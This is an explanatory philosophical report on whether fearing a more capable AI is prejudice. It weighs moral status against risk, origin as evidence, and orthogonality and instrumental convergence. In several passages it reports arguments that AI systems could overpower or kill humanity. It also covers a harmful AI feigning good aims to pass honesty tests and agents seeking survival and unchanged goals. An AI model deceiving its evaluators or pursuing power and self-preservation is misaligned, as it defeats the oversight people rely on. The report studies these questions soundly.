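# Does it matter morally that a more capable intelligence is artificial? Capability, origin and reasonable fear

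## What the question asks

Many people expect artificial intelligence (AI) to overtake human beings at most kinds of work, and many of them find the prospect frightening. Yet they seldom fear another person just for being cleverer. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers disagree about whether this difference is justified. Some consider it a prejudice against machines, similar to prejudice against foreigners. Others think that an artificial intelligence would be dangerous in ways that a gifted person is not. A middle position is that a mind's origin does not affect how much its interests matter but does considerably affect how much risk it brings.

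In this report, capability means how well an agent achieves whatever aims it has, across many kinds of task. A more capable intelligence is an agent, human or not, that is clearly more capable than the people judging it.

### The new colleague

A firm of structural engineers hires a woman from another city. Within a month she is finishing in an afternoon what takes the others a week. She finds mistakes in drawings that two of the partners signed years ago, and she writes better letters to the planning office than the man whose job that is. Her colleagues may envy her, and one or two may worry about their own positions, perhaps with reason. But hardly anyone would fear that she would ruin the firm or hurt the people in it, and if a partner proposed locking her in a room because of her abilities, the others would find it strange.

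Now suppose the firm instead takes on an AI system with exactly her abilities. It does the same afternoon's work, catches the same mistakes and writes the same letters. Should the others fear it more than they feared her, and if so, how much more?

The woman and the AI system can have equal abilities and still differ in other ways. The engineers know without asking that the woman sleeps, that there is only one of her, and that she has a landlord and a former employer they can call. They also know that she grew up among people and learned from them roughly what her colleagues learned growing up. They would have to check whether each of these things was true of the AI system, and several would not be.

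The second version of the case is no longer remote, though it has not quite arrived. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that dates from 1859. He had worked with Claude, the company's AI system, which he said "far outpaced me near the finish line" (Mint, *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Two organisations built around Lean, a language for checking proofs by computer, certified the result a day later. In December the mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understood the proof, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). AI systems have done less well at office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real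 work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the institute's standard for an employee. OpenAI's own estimates, in *Research acceleration* (2026), put its agents' success rate on research tasks that take humans two to four hours at 46% in October, up from 23% in March. The evaluation nonprofit METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that real-world ability is far below what benchmark trends suggest, and that the gap is growing. An AI colleague at the end of 2026 would be far more capable than its human colleagues at parts of the job and not good enough at others.

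### Capability, aims and opportunity

For an agent to be a threat through the pursuit of its aims, it needs capability, harmful aims and opportunity, much as a detective looks for means, motive and opportunity in a suspect. Accidents are different, and a more capable colleague may well have fewer of them. A surgeon has the capability to kill an unconscious patient and an opportunity every working day, but patients accept surgery because they trust her aims. An embittered genius in a prison cell has capability and bad aims but no opportunity. A spiteful four-year-old loose in an office has bad aims and opportunity but little capability.

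The aims need not be hostile. A company that floods a valley to make a reservoir may ruin the farmers there without bearing them any ill will.

One can put the point as a product of probabilities:

P(harm) = P(A) × P(O given A) × P(S given A and O)

Here A is the event that the agent has aims whose pursuit would seriously harm the others, O that it gets an opportunity to pursue them, and S that it succeeds. Capability mainly affects the probability of S. In an invented example, a newcomer to an office has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having such aims and, if she has them, an even chance of getting an opportunity to pursue them. Given that opportunity, an ordinary newcomer would succeed 20% of the time and a brilliant one 90%. Brilliance then raises the danger from 1 in 10,000 to 4.5 in 10,000, which few offices would worry about. If the chance of harmful aims is instead 1 in 10, brilliance raises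 the danger from 1 in 100 to 4.5 in 100. The same difference in ability adds a hundred times as much danger in the second case.

Capability increases the danger from an agent that already has harmful aims and the opportunity to act on them. If either is missing, no amount of capability makes the agent a threat. This is slightly too simple, because a clever agent can also create opportunities, for instance by persuading a colleague to reveal a password. People therefore have some reason to watch capability closely, even though capability alone is not enough to make an agent dangerous.

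Some of the alarm of late 2026 looks different once we separate the three terms. In Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, expects that AI systems emerging from a cycle of self-improvement could "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict". This is a claim about who would win, but whether a conflict would happen depends on what the systems aim at and who commands them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, treated the Riemann proof as a warning sign. In a post reproduced in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he compared it to a private company announcing that it had made a million tons of uranium at 15% enrichment, which is below weapons grade but comes from a process that might go further. The comparison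 is reasonable as a point about capability, but uranium has no aims, and people who fear it fear what somebody will do with it. An argument from the proof to a catastrophe needs a further premise about aims, and the disputants disagree early on about that premise. Many of the more worried ones accept the orthogonality thesis, the claim that nearly any level of intelligence can go together with nearly any final aim.

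### What "artificial" covers

The word "artificial" is vague. The philosophers Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, warn against reading it as "programmed" or "made of silicon", and they doubt that it has a sharp boundary. It is unclear, for example, whether killer bees, genetically engineered viruses or brain cells grown in a vat are artificial. Schwitzgebel and Garza can leave these cases open because, on their view, the answer would not affect how much a being's interests count. The vagueness is a bigger problem for someone who wants to know what to fear. The word covers at least four separate facts.

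- **Substrate** is the material a mind runs on, such as neurons or silicon.
- **Mode of creation** is how the mind came to exist: through birth, or through design and manufacture.
- **Training history** is the data, rewards and corrections that shaped an AI system's behaviour. Parents, schools and employers did the comparable work on the woman from the other city.
- **Social position** is the standing of a thing that somebody owns and that has no kin.

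In this report, an intelligence has an artificial origin if it came to exist through design, training or manufacture rather than through birth and upbringing. The term covers how the intelligence was created and trained, but not what it is made of or its social position.

These facts usually occur together, but they don't have to. The replicants of the film *Blade Runner*, whom Schwitzgebel and Garza discuss, leave the factory as adults with fictional memories, yet are biologically almost indistinguishable from human beings. An emulation of a particular person's brain would run on silicon, but its character would come from a human childhood. And a legislature could end the ownership of AI systems without changing anything inside them.

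These features also bear on different parts of a threat. Knowing that a system runs on silicon reveals very little about its aims, but it matters more for opportunity, because the same program can run on many machines at once. Training history bears most directly on aims. If the training went wrong, the system may be misaligned, meaning that its aims or conduct depart from what its makers or users intend. An owner who can switch the system off limits its opportunities, but an owner can also give it orders, so engineers have to consider the owner's aims too. A system without kin lacks one of the ordinary restraints on people, which is concern about disappointing relatives or harming the family's reputation.

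### Fear that fits its object

Philosophers of emotion say that an emotion can fit or fail to fit its object. Fear fits when its object really is dangerous to whoever fears it. Fear of a charging bull is therefore fitting, while fear of a harmless house spider is not, however strong it is.

Whether a fear fits is different from whether it has good grounds. Suppose one of the engineers fears the new woman because of her accent, and she happens to be planning to empty the firm's accounts. His fear fits, but it is still prejudice, because her accent was not evidence that she was dangerous. Suppose instead that she is harmless, but a rival has sent the firm a convincing forged letter about her violent past. A colleague who believes the letter has a reasonable fear that does not fit. The charge of prejudice concerns grounds, so whether people who fear AI systems are prejudiced is a separate question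 from whether those systems are dangerous.

Explaining where the fear comes from also doesn't settle whether it is justified. *Between Fear and Desire, the Monster Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) applies monster theory, which reads a culture's monsters as expressions of its own anxieties, and interprets fear of a rogue AI as often a fear of human destructiveness. That may be right, but a man who fears dogs because of something that happened when he was five may still be facing a dangerous one.

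Good grounds for fear require evidence, and outsiders do not have all of it. Mother Jones reports that four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was moving very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of AI models themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted a majority of the evidence the researchers had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the material could help other developers go faster. A member of the public deciding how worried to be is like an engineer who is told that the newcomer has references but is not allowed to read most of them.

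The question also covers acting on such feelings. An engineer who feels uneasy about the woman and keeps half an eye on her does her little harm. Confinement does her more harm, since the firm might bar her from the network or forbid her to speak to clients. Pre-emption means acting against her before she has done anything wrong, say by dismissing her or having her arrested, and it needs much stronger evidence than unease does. How much the same measures would harm an AI system depends on its moral status, the degree to which a being's interests count for its own sake. Switching off a system with no moral status wrongs nobody, except perhaps its owner, but confining one with the moral status of a person needs the same sort of justification as confining the woman.

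Moral status and danger vary independently. A murderer has the full moral status of a human being and a smallpox virus has none, but both are dangerous.

### The argument in steps

The case for calling the fear prejudice runs as follows.

1. People do not fear other people merely for being more capable.
2. A more capable AI system differs from a more capable person only in origin.
3. Origin is morally irrelevant.
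4. So fear of a more capable AI system is prejudice.

Step 1 needs to be changed slightly to say that people are *right* not to fear those who are merely capable. Otherwise, the consistent response might be to start fearing them, and the rest of the argument would not follow.

The economist Robin Hanson comes closest to accepting the whole argument. In Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, he attributes the fear partly to prejudice and partly to ignorance of what future AIs will be like.

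Most people who think the fear is justified reject step 2. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks down speakers' opinions about AI risk into chains of reasoning, records one pattern in five chains from four speakers: a superintelligent AI need not be conscious, embodied or similar to a human mind, so its goals and methods may lie outside human imagination, and people will therefore fail to recognise or predict what it does. This reasoning does not depend on the AI having been made rather than born, and a visitor from another star would raise the same worry. People who reason this way can accept that origin itself is irrelevant and still deny that the AI system differs from the woman only in what it is made of.

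Others dispute step 1. They say the engineers are calm less because of her character than because of her circumstances. She lives under the law, has rivals, and could not defeat the whole office. Many people would fear an equally able person who led an army that answered to nobody. On this view, step 1 holds only while such restraints are in place, and it applies to an AI system only if similar restraints bind it.

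Step 3 can be read as a claim about moral status or about risk. Schwitzgebel and Garza accept it as a claim about moral status, which they rest on psychological and social properties alone. A person who believes that one owes more to one's own kind, as to one's family, may reject even that claim. The middle position accepts step 3 for moral status but denies it for risk. On this view, origin is not intrinsically relevant, since it does not itself change what people owe to a being, but it is relevant as evidence of how likely the being is to have harmful aims. This is probably the most natural reply to the argument. But among humans, judging an individual by what is statistically likely of her group is a large part of what people mean by prejudice. Those who take the middle position therefore have to explain why the engineers may treat "trained in a data centre" as a clue to a colleague's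 aims when they may not treat "from another city" as one.

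## Moral arguments about origin

### The non-discrimination principles

People who say that an AI's origin is morally irrelevant usually mean that it doesn't affect the AI's moral status. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this claim early, in *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds* (2001), a list of seven principles for people who might one day create new minds. He holds that whether a being runs on silicon or biological tissue makes no moral difference if it makes no difference to how the being functions or to its consciousness. He calls the opposite view "carbon-chauvinism" and objects to it on the same grounds as racism. He also holds that how a being came to exist, including by deliberate design, does not affect its moral status.

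Bostrom and Yudkowsky later stated these two ideas more precisely in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* by considering two beings that function alike and have the same conscious experiences.

- **Substrate non-discrimination:** if the only difference between them is what they run on, their moral status is the same.
- **Ontogeny non-discrimination:** if the only difference between them is how they came to exist, their moral status is the same. (Ontogeny is a biologist's word for the development of an individual organism.)

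Both principles are conditional, so they are easier to accept than they look. Someone certain that no computer could be conscious can accept both, because on that view no computer will ever meet the condition.

Support for ontogeny non-discrimination comes mostly from human cases. Parents already make deliberate choices about having children, through family planning, in vitro fertilisation and the selection of eggs and sperm, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky do not think these choices have to affect the child's moral status. Even people who oppose human cloning generally accept that a cloned baby would have the same moral status as any other. How a child is created can still matter indirectly. If a procedure caused a fetus to develop without a brain, the child's moral status would differ from that of other children, but only because the child had no mind. A child with the same condition from natural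 causes would have the same status.

### No relevant difference

Schwitzgebel and Garza supply an argument for what Bostrom mostly asserts. It has two premises.

Schwitzgebel and Garza's first premise is that if one being deserves more moral consideration than another, some relevant difference between them must explain why. They think denying this would make ethics implausibly arbitrary. From this premise they derive what they call the Difference Test, under which anyone who favours one kind of being over another should be able to point to the difference that justifies it, and anyone who can't may be suspected of bias. Egalitarians have long put the same challenge to people who ranked others by skin colour or ancestry.

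Their second premise is that there could be AIs that do not differ from human beings in any such respect. It follows that there could be AIs that deserve about as much moral consideration as human beings do. The argument does not depend on any such AI existing now or ever being built. It also leaves open which differences are relevant. A follower of Kant would look to rational capacities, and a utilitarian to pleasure and pain.

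Schwitzgebel and Garza argue that only psychological and social properties bear directly on moral status, for two reasons. First, the well-known modern secular theories of moral status all rely on such properties. Second, when people imagine a wide range of cases in detail, as good science fiction helps them do, they seem to find that a character's body does not matter morally in itself. The second reason is weaker, since novelists often write robots to win the reader's sympathy, and Schwitzgebel and Garza themselves warn that intuitions about strange minds may be unreliable.

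Most objections are to the second premise. Some critics suspect that anything artificial must lack consciousness, free will or genuine insight, drawing on arguments from John Searle, Ada Lovelace and Roger Penrose. But those arguments concern particular kinds of machine. Lovelace was writing about Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, and Searle and Penrose both allow that a very different artificial system might have what they think ordinary computers lack. Critics would have to show that every possible artificial mind lacks one of these qualities, and nobody has come close to doing so. Other critics point out that AIs can be copied, or that they owe their existence to their makers.

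Another argument appeals to gradual replacement. A person who gets an artificial leg keeps all her rights. She should also keep them if a surgeon replaces a small damaged part of her brain with an artificial part that contributes to her psychology in exactly the same way and leaves her relationships unchanged. The surgeon could repeat this until nothing biological is left. If no single step reduced her rights, she would still have all of them once she was wholly artificial.

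The argument assumes that each replacement preserves her consciousness exactly, as Schwitzgebel and Garza acknowledge. If each replacement reduced her consciousness by a thousandth, a thousand replacements could eliminate it, and someone who thinks that consciousness depends on living neurons will say that this would happen. The argument also supports substrate non-discrimination better than ontogeny non-discrimination. The woman at the end of the process is made of artificial parts, but she was born and grew up among people, so she does not have an artificial origin in this report's sense. Extending the argument to a mind made in a factory requires the further premise that a duplicate of her assembled from scratch would have the same status.

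According to the objection from otherness, people could owe less, or nothing, to an AI that was psychologically similar to them, because it is not a member of their group. One version, which borrows from Thomas Hobbes, holds that people owe nothing to beings with whom they have no social contract. Another holds that obligations weaken with distance, from family to neighbours to fellow citizens to foreigners, and perhaps end with our own species. Schwitzgebel and Garza reply that it would plainly be wrong to torture or kill an intelligent alien without a very compelling reason, whatever group it belonged to. They also describe a society in which some people have artificial brains and neither they nor their friends know it. Denying these people full moral concern after discovering the truth would be "a cruel moral mistake", they write. Schwitzgebel (2023) calls the species-based objection "noxious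 bigotry" in *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*.

The example of the hidden neighbours is a strong case about moral status, but it doesn't help anyone decide what to fear, because the neighbours have, by stipulation, the same psychology as everyone else and have lived blamelessly among their friends for years. The engineers in the earlier example have no such assurance about their AI colleague.

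Some utilitarians extend the Difference Test from moral status to policy. They argue that anyone who would treat AI systems as property to be controlled, or deny them the freedom to pursue their own goals, but would not treat a human adult that way, owes a specific ethical reason beyond the AI's not being human. This demand is fair, and it has at least two kinds of answer. One is that the system is not conscious, though anyone who thinks consciousness depends on how a system is organised, whatever it is made of, cannot be very confident of that. The other is that the system is dangerous, which meets the demand if there is evidence for it.

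### Loyalty to humanity

Critics such as Peter Singer call the preference for human beings speciesism, by analogy with racism and sexism. The English philosopher Bernard Williams defends this preference in his essay *The Human Prejudice*.

Williams begins by denying that there is any cosmic point of view from which human beings, or anything else, could be important, though earlier humanists relied on one. He thinks it is enough that human beings matter to human beings. When rescuers hear that there are human beings in a burning building, they act on that fact alone, without first asking how well the people inside can reason.

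*A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau, 2016) reconstructs and defends Williams's essay, and argues that the analogy with racism is weaker than it looks. Racists who try to justify themselves usually appeal to further claims, for instance about intelligence, and these turn out to be rationalisations. "It's a human being" seems to work as a reason without further support. Critics would like to replace it with a list of properties, such as rationality or the capacity to suffer, but they then have to explain why those properties matter. If they matter because people care about them, people care about humanity too. If they matter because the world is simply better for containing them, the critic has brought back the cosmic point of view. Williams does not take this as a licence for cruelty. He thinks humans are already disposed to extend sympathy to other animals.

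Williams then imagines aliens who are cleverer and morally better than human beings. They conclude that the universe would improve if they painlessly rid humanity of its prejudices and some of its cultural peculiarities. Someone who goes only by the list of properties may have trouble explaining why anyone should resist. Williams thinks that resistance would make sense, just as it can make sense for a people to defend its way of life against a stronger people that proposes to absorb it. The only question left at that point is "Which side are you on?", as quoted from him in Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011).

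Some people in AI have given the other answer. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares quote the AI researcher Richard Sutton, who asked an audience to consider whether it would be so bad if AIs took over and killed everyone. They also cite a New York Times report that Google co-founder Larry Page called Elon Musk a "specieist" for worrying about such an outcome. Williams's essay is a strong reply to Sutton and Page, because a person who does not want humanity replaced by something better has made no mistake in reasoning.

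The bioethicist Julian Savulescu raises a more damaging objection. He argues that species membership is arbitrary, a matter of chromosomes and of who can breed with whom, and he expects that people would not be much bothered to learn that half of the human population had been silicon-based all along. Grau answers that Williams had in mind the everyday idea of a human being, which is older than genetics, and that the silicon-based half would count as human in that sense. This answer seems right, but it creates a problem for anyone who wants to use Williams against AI. If silicon-based neighbours can be human in the sense that matters, then loyalty to humanity depends on a shared life rather than on substrate, and perhaps not on origin either. Schwitzgebel and Garza reach the same conclusion about their hidden neighbours by opposite reasoning.

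Group loyalty also has a bad record, as Williams knew. The teaching notes *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)* ask which loyalties are acceptable and why partiality, which departs from equal treatment, should ever be exempt from justification. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016), in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, try to justify partiality for humanity. A man who can save either his brother or two strangers from drowning may save his brother, because the relationship is valuable for its own sake. But it would be wrong for him to save one person rather than two because the one is of his own race. So partiality for humanity must also rest on a valuable relationship, and Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu suggest the biological and cultural history over which human beings together developed the capacities that make them persons.

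Pugh and colleagues test the idea with two imagined fires. In the first, a rescuer can save either a permanently unconscious human being or a benevolent extraterrestrial with all the capacities of a person, and she should save the extraterrestrial. In the second, the human being is a person too, and they think she may plausibly choose the human. But this reason to favour the human is weak. It applies only once people have met their more stringent duties to non-human persons, so it might break a tie but would not permit them to mistreat anyone. Pugh and colleagues also admit that if the account fails, the preference for humans may be a bias no better than racism.

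The extraterrestrial in both fires is benevolent. The rescuer who leaves it behind does not think it is dangerous, just as a mother who saves her own child first does not think the neighbour's child is dangerous. Partiality is about whom to help when one cannot help everyone. It does not change the chance of harmful aims, the chance of an opportunity or the chance of success, which are the three terms in the earlier formula for the probability of harm.

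But loyalty can change what counts as a harm. On an impartial view, it is hard to say what anyone loses if kind and capable AI systems painlessly replace human ways of living with better ones. On Williams's view, people lose something they were entitled to keep. Pugh and his co-authors discuss a related thought from the philosopher G. A. Cohen. One might reasonably refuse to knock down the Great Pyramid to build a finer one, and Cohen counts the fact "that they are us" among the reasons to preserve human beings. Fear of being superseded can therefore be fitting even if nobody would be hurt in the ordinary sense. The fear must still rest on evidence that AI systems would supersede anyone, which loyalty does not provide.

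Relationships can also favour an AI over a human being. Schwitzgebel and Garza argue that people who create a human-like AI would owe it more than they owe a human stranger, much as parents owe more to their own child, because they are responsible for its existence and largely for its character.

### Equal and dangerous

Moral status and danger vary independently, as the examples of the murderer and the smallpox virus show. If the firm's AI colleague had the full moral status of a person, the engineers would have to take its interests as seriously as the woman's, but they still wouldn't know whether it was safe.

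Bostrom, who wrote of "carbon-chauvinism", saw no conflict between equality and caution about creating new beings. In the same list as his principles about substrate and origin, he holds that people should not create beings that they expect to harm the interests of existing persons. He adds that creators share responsibility for what their creations do, to the extent that they control how those creations turn out.

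Moral status might even add to the worry. In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, Schwitzgebel considers whether some future beings could matter more than humans, as humans are generally thought to matter more than frogs. Greater intelligence alone probably would not be enough. People do not think their more rational friends deserve more moral consideration, which suggests a threshold above which everyone counts equally. But he does not rule out a being with some further valuable capacity that humans cannot imagine, or one that can split into a hundred copies and merge again, making it unclear how many votes it should get. If such a being existed, its interests might properly override human ones, giving humans a new reason for unease even if its morals were excellent.

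A reader of that essay replied that none of this would matter if the being were a threat. If a mutation turned cows into brilliant inventors and conspirators who planned to trade places with people in the food chain, the reader argued, people would be right to wipe them out. But if the cows were brilliant and had no such plan, the case for exterminating them would be much harder to make.

Yudkowsky and Soares are the best evidence that fear of AI doesn't have to come from contempt for it. They say they care about the welfare of minds in general, including minds that run on transistors and have values nothing like their own. They think humanity should eventually build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, but that on the current path it will very probably kill everyone.

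They expect this because they think that most possible minds do not care about variety, sentience or leaving room for others, and that a superintelligence of this kind would take the resources that every other civilisation needs, including alien ones. In what they call a "cosmic paradox of tolerance", people who want a future with many sorts of mind cannot hand control of it to a mind that would get rid of the others. Soares illustrates the point with a parable in which an AI burns every living thing for fuel and then fills galaxies with complex puppet shows, no two alike, with nobody left to watch them.

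An impartial utilitarian might answer that, for all we know, an AI civilisation could as easily be better than the human one as worse. That would be a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's forecast about the far future, but it would not make the deaths of people now alive any less terrible or show that the two are prejudiced against silicon. The weak point in their position is the inference from what most possible minds would want to what the minds that companies actually train will want. They may be badly wrong about that, but it is a factual question about aims, and the non-discrimination principles do not bear on it.

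### Origin as evidence

The middle position described earlier holds that origin matters to risk only as a clue. The idea of screening off makes this more precise. A falling barometer is a sign that a storm is coming, but a sailor who already knows the air pressure learns nothing more about the storm from the barometer, so the pressure is said to screen off the barometer reading.

Aims, capability and position may screen off origin in the same way. Position here means the agent's opportunities and restraints, such as what it has access to, who can give it orders and who can stop it. If the claim is right, then

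P(harm given aims, capability, position and origin) = P(harm given aims, capability and position)

Two colleagues with the same abilities, the same position and the same aims, held equally firmly, are equally dangerous, even if one is human and the other artificial. Similarly, once we knew what condition the child born without a brain had, how the condition arose made no difference to the child's moral status.

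All this assumes that somebody knows an AI's aims, and usually nobody does. Bostrom and Yudkowsky point out that the programmers of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, could not predict its individual moves and could be confident only that it would steer towards winning positions. Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that checking the safety of a system that acts across many areas of life means checking what it is trying to do, which is much harder than checking how a toaster will behave.

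When an intelligence's aims are unknown, its origin may be evidence of what they are. In a passage reprinted in Hot Air's *You should be terrified of superintelligent machines* (2014), Bostrom argues that an intelligent alien would presumably have evolved, so we could guess that it cared about things like food, injury or offspring. If it came from a social species, it might also feel loyalty to its group and resent free riders. An AI need not have any of these motives and could be much less like a human than the alien is. Bostrom wrote this before companies trained their leading systems on vast amounts of human writing. That training may make the systems more human-like than he expected, or may only make them sound that way. Either way, the useful evidence is how a system was trained. An engineer who knows in detail how it came to have its dispositions learns little more from the fact that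 it is artificial.

Here is an invented example of how such a clue combines with other evidence. A firm puts every newcomer through a test of honesty. Before the test, the chance that a newcomer has seriously harmful aims is 1% for a person and 10% for a new AI system. Harmless newcomers pass 99% of the time and harmful ones 20% of the time. For the AI system, the chance of harmful aims after a pass is

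(0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.99) = 0.020 / 0.911 ≈ 2.2%

The same calculation for the person gives about 0.2%. Both are now much less likely to be harmful, but the AI system's probability is still roughly ten times the person's, even though their test results are the same.

| Chance of harmful aims | Person | New AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 1% | 10% |
| After one pass | 0.2% | 2.2% |
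| After two independent passes | 0.04% | 0.45% |
| After any number of passes, if harmful newcomers pass 99% of the time | 1% | 10% |

Good test results quickly outweigh the disadvantage of origin. After two independent passes, the AI system's risk is 0.45%, less than half that of an untested person. An engineer who still treated the system as a 10% risk would be ignoring the evidence.

The worrying case is the last row of the table, where harmful newcomers understand what the test is for and can feign well enough to pass 99% of the time, as often as harmless ones do. The firm then learns nothing from a pass, and more testing of the same kind does not help. Its assessment of the risk depends entirely on the starting figures of 1% and 10%. The figure for a person could be based on long experience of how people behave at work. Any figure for a new kind of AI system would be based on much less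 experience, and it would be hard to refute someone who put it at 0.1% or at 50%.

Capability may make an agent with bad aims better at hiding them, though it doesn't give an agent bad aims. A gifted fraudster can also pass an interview. The engineers don't worry about the woman from the other city because she was unlikely to have bad aims to begin with, and that remains true even if the interview was worthless.

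### Judging an individual by its group

The engineers may still be doing something wrong. Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe a bank whose algorithm turns down black applicants for mortgages although it never sees their race. An auditor might find that it marks down people who have lived in poor areas. Even if such addresses do predict missed payments, many people would feel that the bank had wronged an applicant who would have paid on time. Philosophers call this statistical discrimination, and they disagree about what is wrong with it.

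Rima Basu argues that a belief can wrong the person it is about, even if the statistics behind it are sound. A waiter who assumes from accurate figures that a black diner will leave a poor tip wrongs the diner, on this view, even if he serves him as well as anyone else. Basu combines this with moral encroachment, the idea that how morally bad a mistake would be affects how much evidence a belief needs, so a statistic alone is not enough when a mistake would demean someone.

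Renée Jorgensen Bolinger argues that the fault lies in accepting a conclusion, which means treating it as settled in one's reasoning. If most of the Salvadoreans who work at a school are janitors, a visitor may justifiably think that a Salvadorean he meets there is probably a janitor. But he should not assume so and hand the man a mop, given the harm he would do if he were wrong. Critics of both philosophers say that beliefs should depend only on evidence, and that the wrong lies in how people act on them.

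How far this applies to an AI system depends partly on whether the system can be wronged. If it has no moral status, a mistaken suspicion does not wrong it, though the firm may lose a useful colleague. Schwitzgebel expects that some AI systems will have a moral status open to reasonable doubt, and that people will have to either sacrifice real human interests for things that may have no interests worth the sacrifice, or gravely mistreat beings that may be persons. A system whose status is in doubt deserves some protection from careless judgement, but probably less than the woman does.

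Racial generalisations do so much damage partly because the mistakes fall repeatedly on the same people, on top of older injustices. AI systems have no comparable history, although one could begin if they turn out to be persons and people keep treating them as property.

Training causes an AI system's aims, whereas a city of birth does not cause a person's, and this difference has some moral weight. A firm may ask where an engineer trained, because her training produced her skill. But a causal link is not enough by itself to justify judging someone by origin. Suppose that growing up in a violent home makes people somewhat more likely to be violent. It would still be wrong to treat a woman from such a home as violent when nothing in her own conduct suggested it.

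Her case differs from the AI system's because there is other evidence about her. She has former colleagues, a record of conduct and a life that others can ask about, so there is little excuse for judging her by her group. For a new AI system, the only evidence may be its training history and some test results that it could have feigned. Mistakes about the system can also do harm in either direction. Moral encroachment normally makes it harder to justify thinking badly of someone, because a false suspicion hurts that person. If wrongly believing that the system is safe could get many people killed, the same reasoning makes that belief harder to justify.

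So the engineers may treat "trained in a data centre" as a reason to start with a higher estimate of the chance of harm and to check more carefully, as Bolinger's view allows, but not as proof that the system is harmful. They can infer almost nothing about the woman's aims from her being "from another city", but they can ring her last employer.

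## Theoretical arguments about capability and threat

### Intelligence and the wish to dominate

The engineers may start with a higher estimate of harm for the AI system than for the woman, but whether its brilliance should raise that estimate further is a separate question. The psychologist Steven Pinker and the AI researcher Yann LeCun have argued that intelligence is distinct from a wish to dominate. On this view, people confuse the two because they are thinking of humans, who evolved both large brains and an appetite for rank. A machine that did not evolve by competing for mates or territory could be intelligent without wanting rank. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) cites both men for the suggestion that fear of power-seeking AI comes from anthropomorphism, the habit of seeing human traits in things that lack them.

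Everyday experience supports Pinker and LeCun's view. Many brilliant mathematicians try hard to avoid becoming head of department, and few people think presidents and generals are the cleverest people in their countries.

But the argument removes only one reason for fear. Even if intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, it does not obviously bring kindness. An agent without that wish can still push others aside because doing so helps it get something else, as a company does when it floods a valley. Most theorists who fear AI have this kind of harm in mind.

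### What the orthogonality thesis claims

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that nearly any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with nearly any final aim. A final aim is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental aim is something it wants as a means. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow illustrates the thesis with an arbitrarily intelligent AI that wants only to make paperclips, dance the Macarena or reshape the Earth into a tetrahedron.

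The thesis concerns what is possible and does not imply that intelligence and aims are statistically independent. People of any height can speak Dutch, yet the average Dutch speaker is unusually tall. Similarly, every combination of intelligence and aims might be possible even if the most intelligent systems that companies build mostly share a few aims, good or bad.

The thesis also does not predict the aims of any actual system. Gallow points out that an AI trained for a particular task may well be more likely to want to perform that task than to want any of the countless other things it could have wanted. He sets this worry aside only to test the rest of the argument.

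Some people state the thesis more strongly, including Gallow, who formulates it as the claim that nothing in the nature of intelligence makes an agent more inclined to want some things than others. Someone can accept that a genius might care only about paperclips and still reject this stronger claim. Tarsney's argument in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) requires only a modest version, that a system may reason superbly about means without caring about human welfare or disliking power, so its intelligence guarantees nothing about its aims.

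Pinker and LeCun's point is close to a special case of the modest version. A very intelligent agent could lack any wish to dominate, but it could also lack any concern for the people around it, so the thesis by itself is no more reason for alarm than for comfort.

### Would a wiser agent be kinder?

Moral rationalists reject the orthogonality thesis, at least for fully rational agents. They hold, as Kant did, that moral requirements are requirements of reason, so an agent that reasoned well enough would recognise and act on them. If they are right, a more capable intelligence might treat people better than people treat each other, as some lay people expect.

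The British philosopher Derek Parfit described a case that gives the view some appeal. He imagined a man who cares about his own pain in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight pain on Wednesday. He may know all the facts and choose his means perfectly, yet his preference seems irrational. If that preference can be irrational, perhaps cruelty can be too. David Hume thought neither could be, because an agent can use reason only to find the means to what it already wants. He held that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger.

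People who fear AI do not have to settle this dispute, because rationalism would reassure them only if three further assumptions held. The first is that capability includes moral insight. This isn't obvious, because a system could excel at chemistry, persuasion and strategy but be obtuse about ethics. A rationalist may call such a system less than fully rational, but it would be no safer. The second is that the system would act on its moral insight. Fraudsters can know that fraud is wrong and still commit it. The third is that this insight would favour humans. An agent that took the suffering of farm animals fully seriously might judge humans harshly for farming them.

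### The same means for different ends

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Bostrom in 2012 argued that agents with very different final aims would seek many of the same means, a claim now known as instrumental convergence. Bostrom's list of these means includes survival, keeping one's final aims unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Their argument gives a reason for fear that does not depend on malice.

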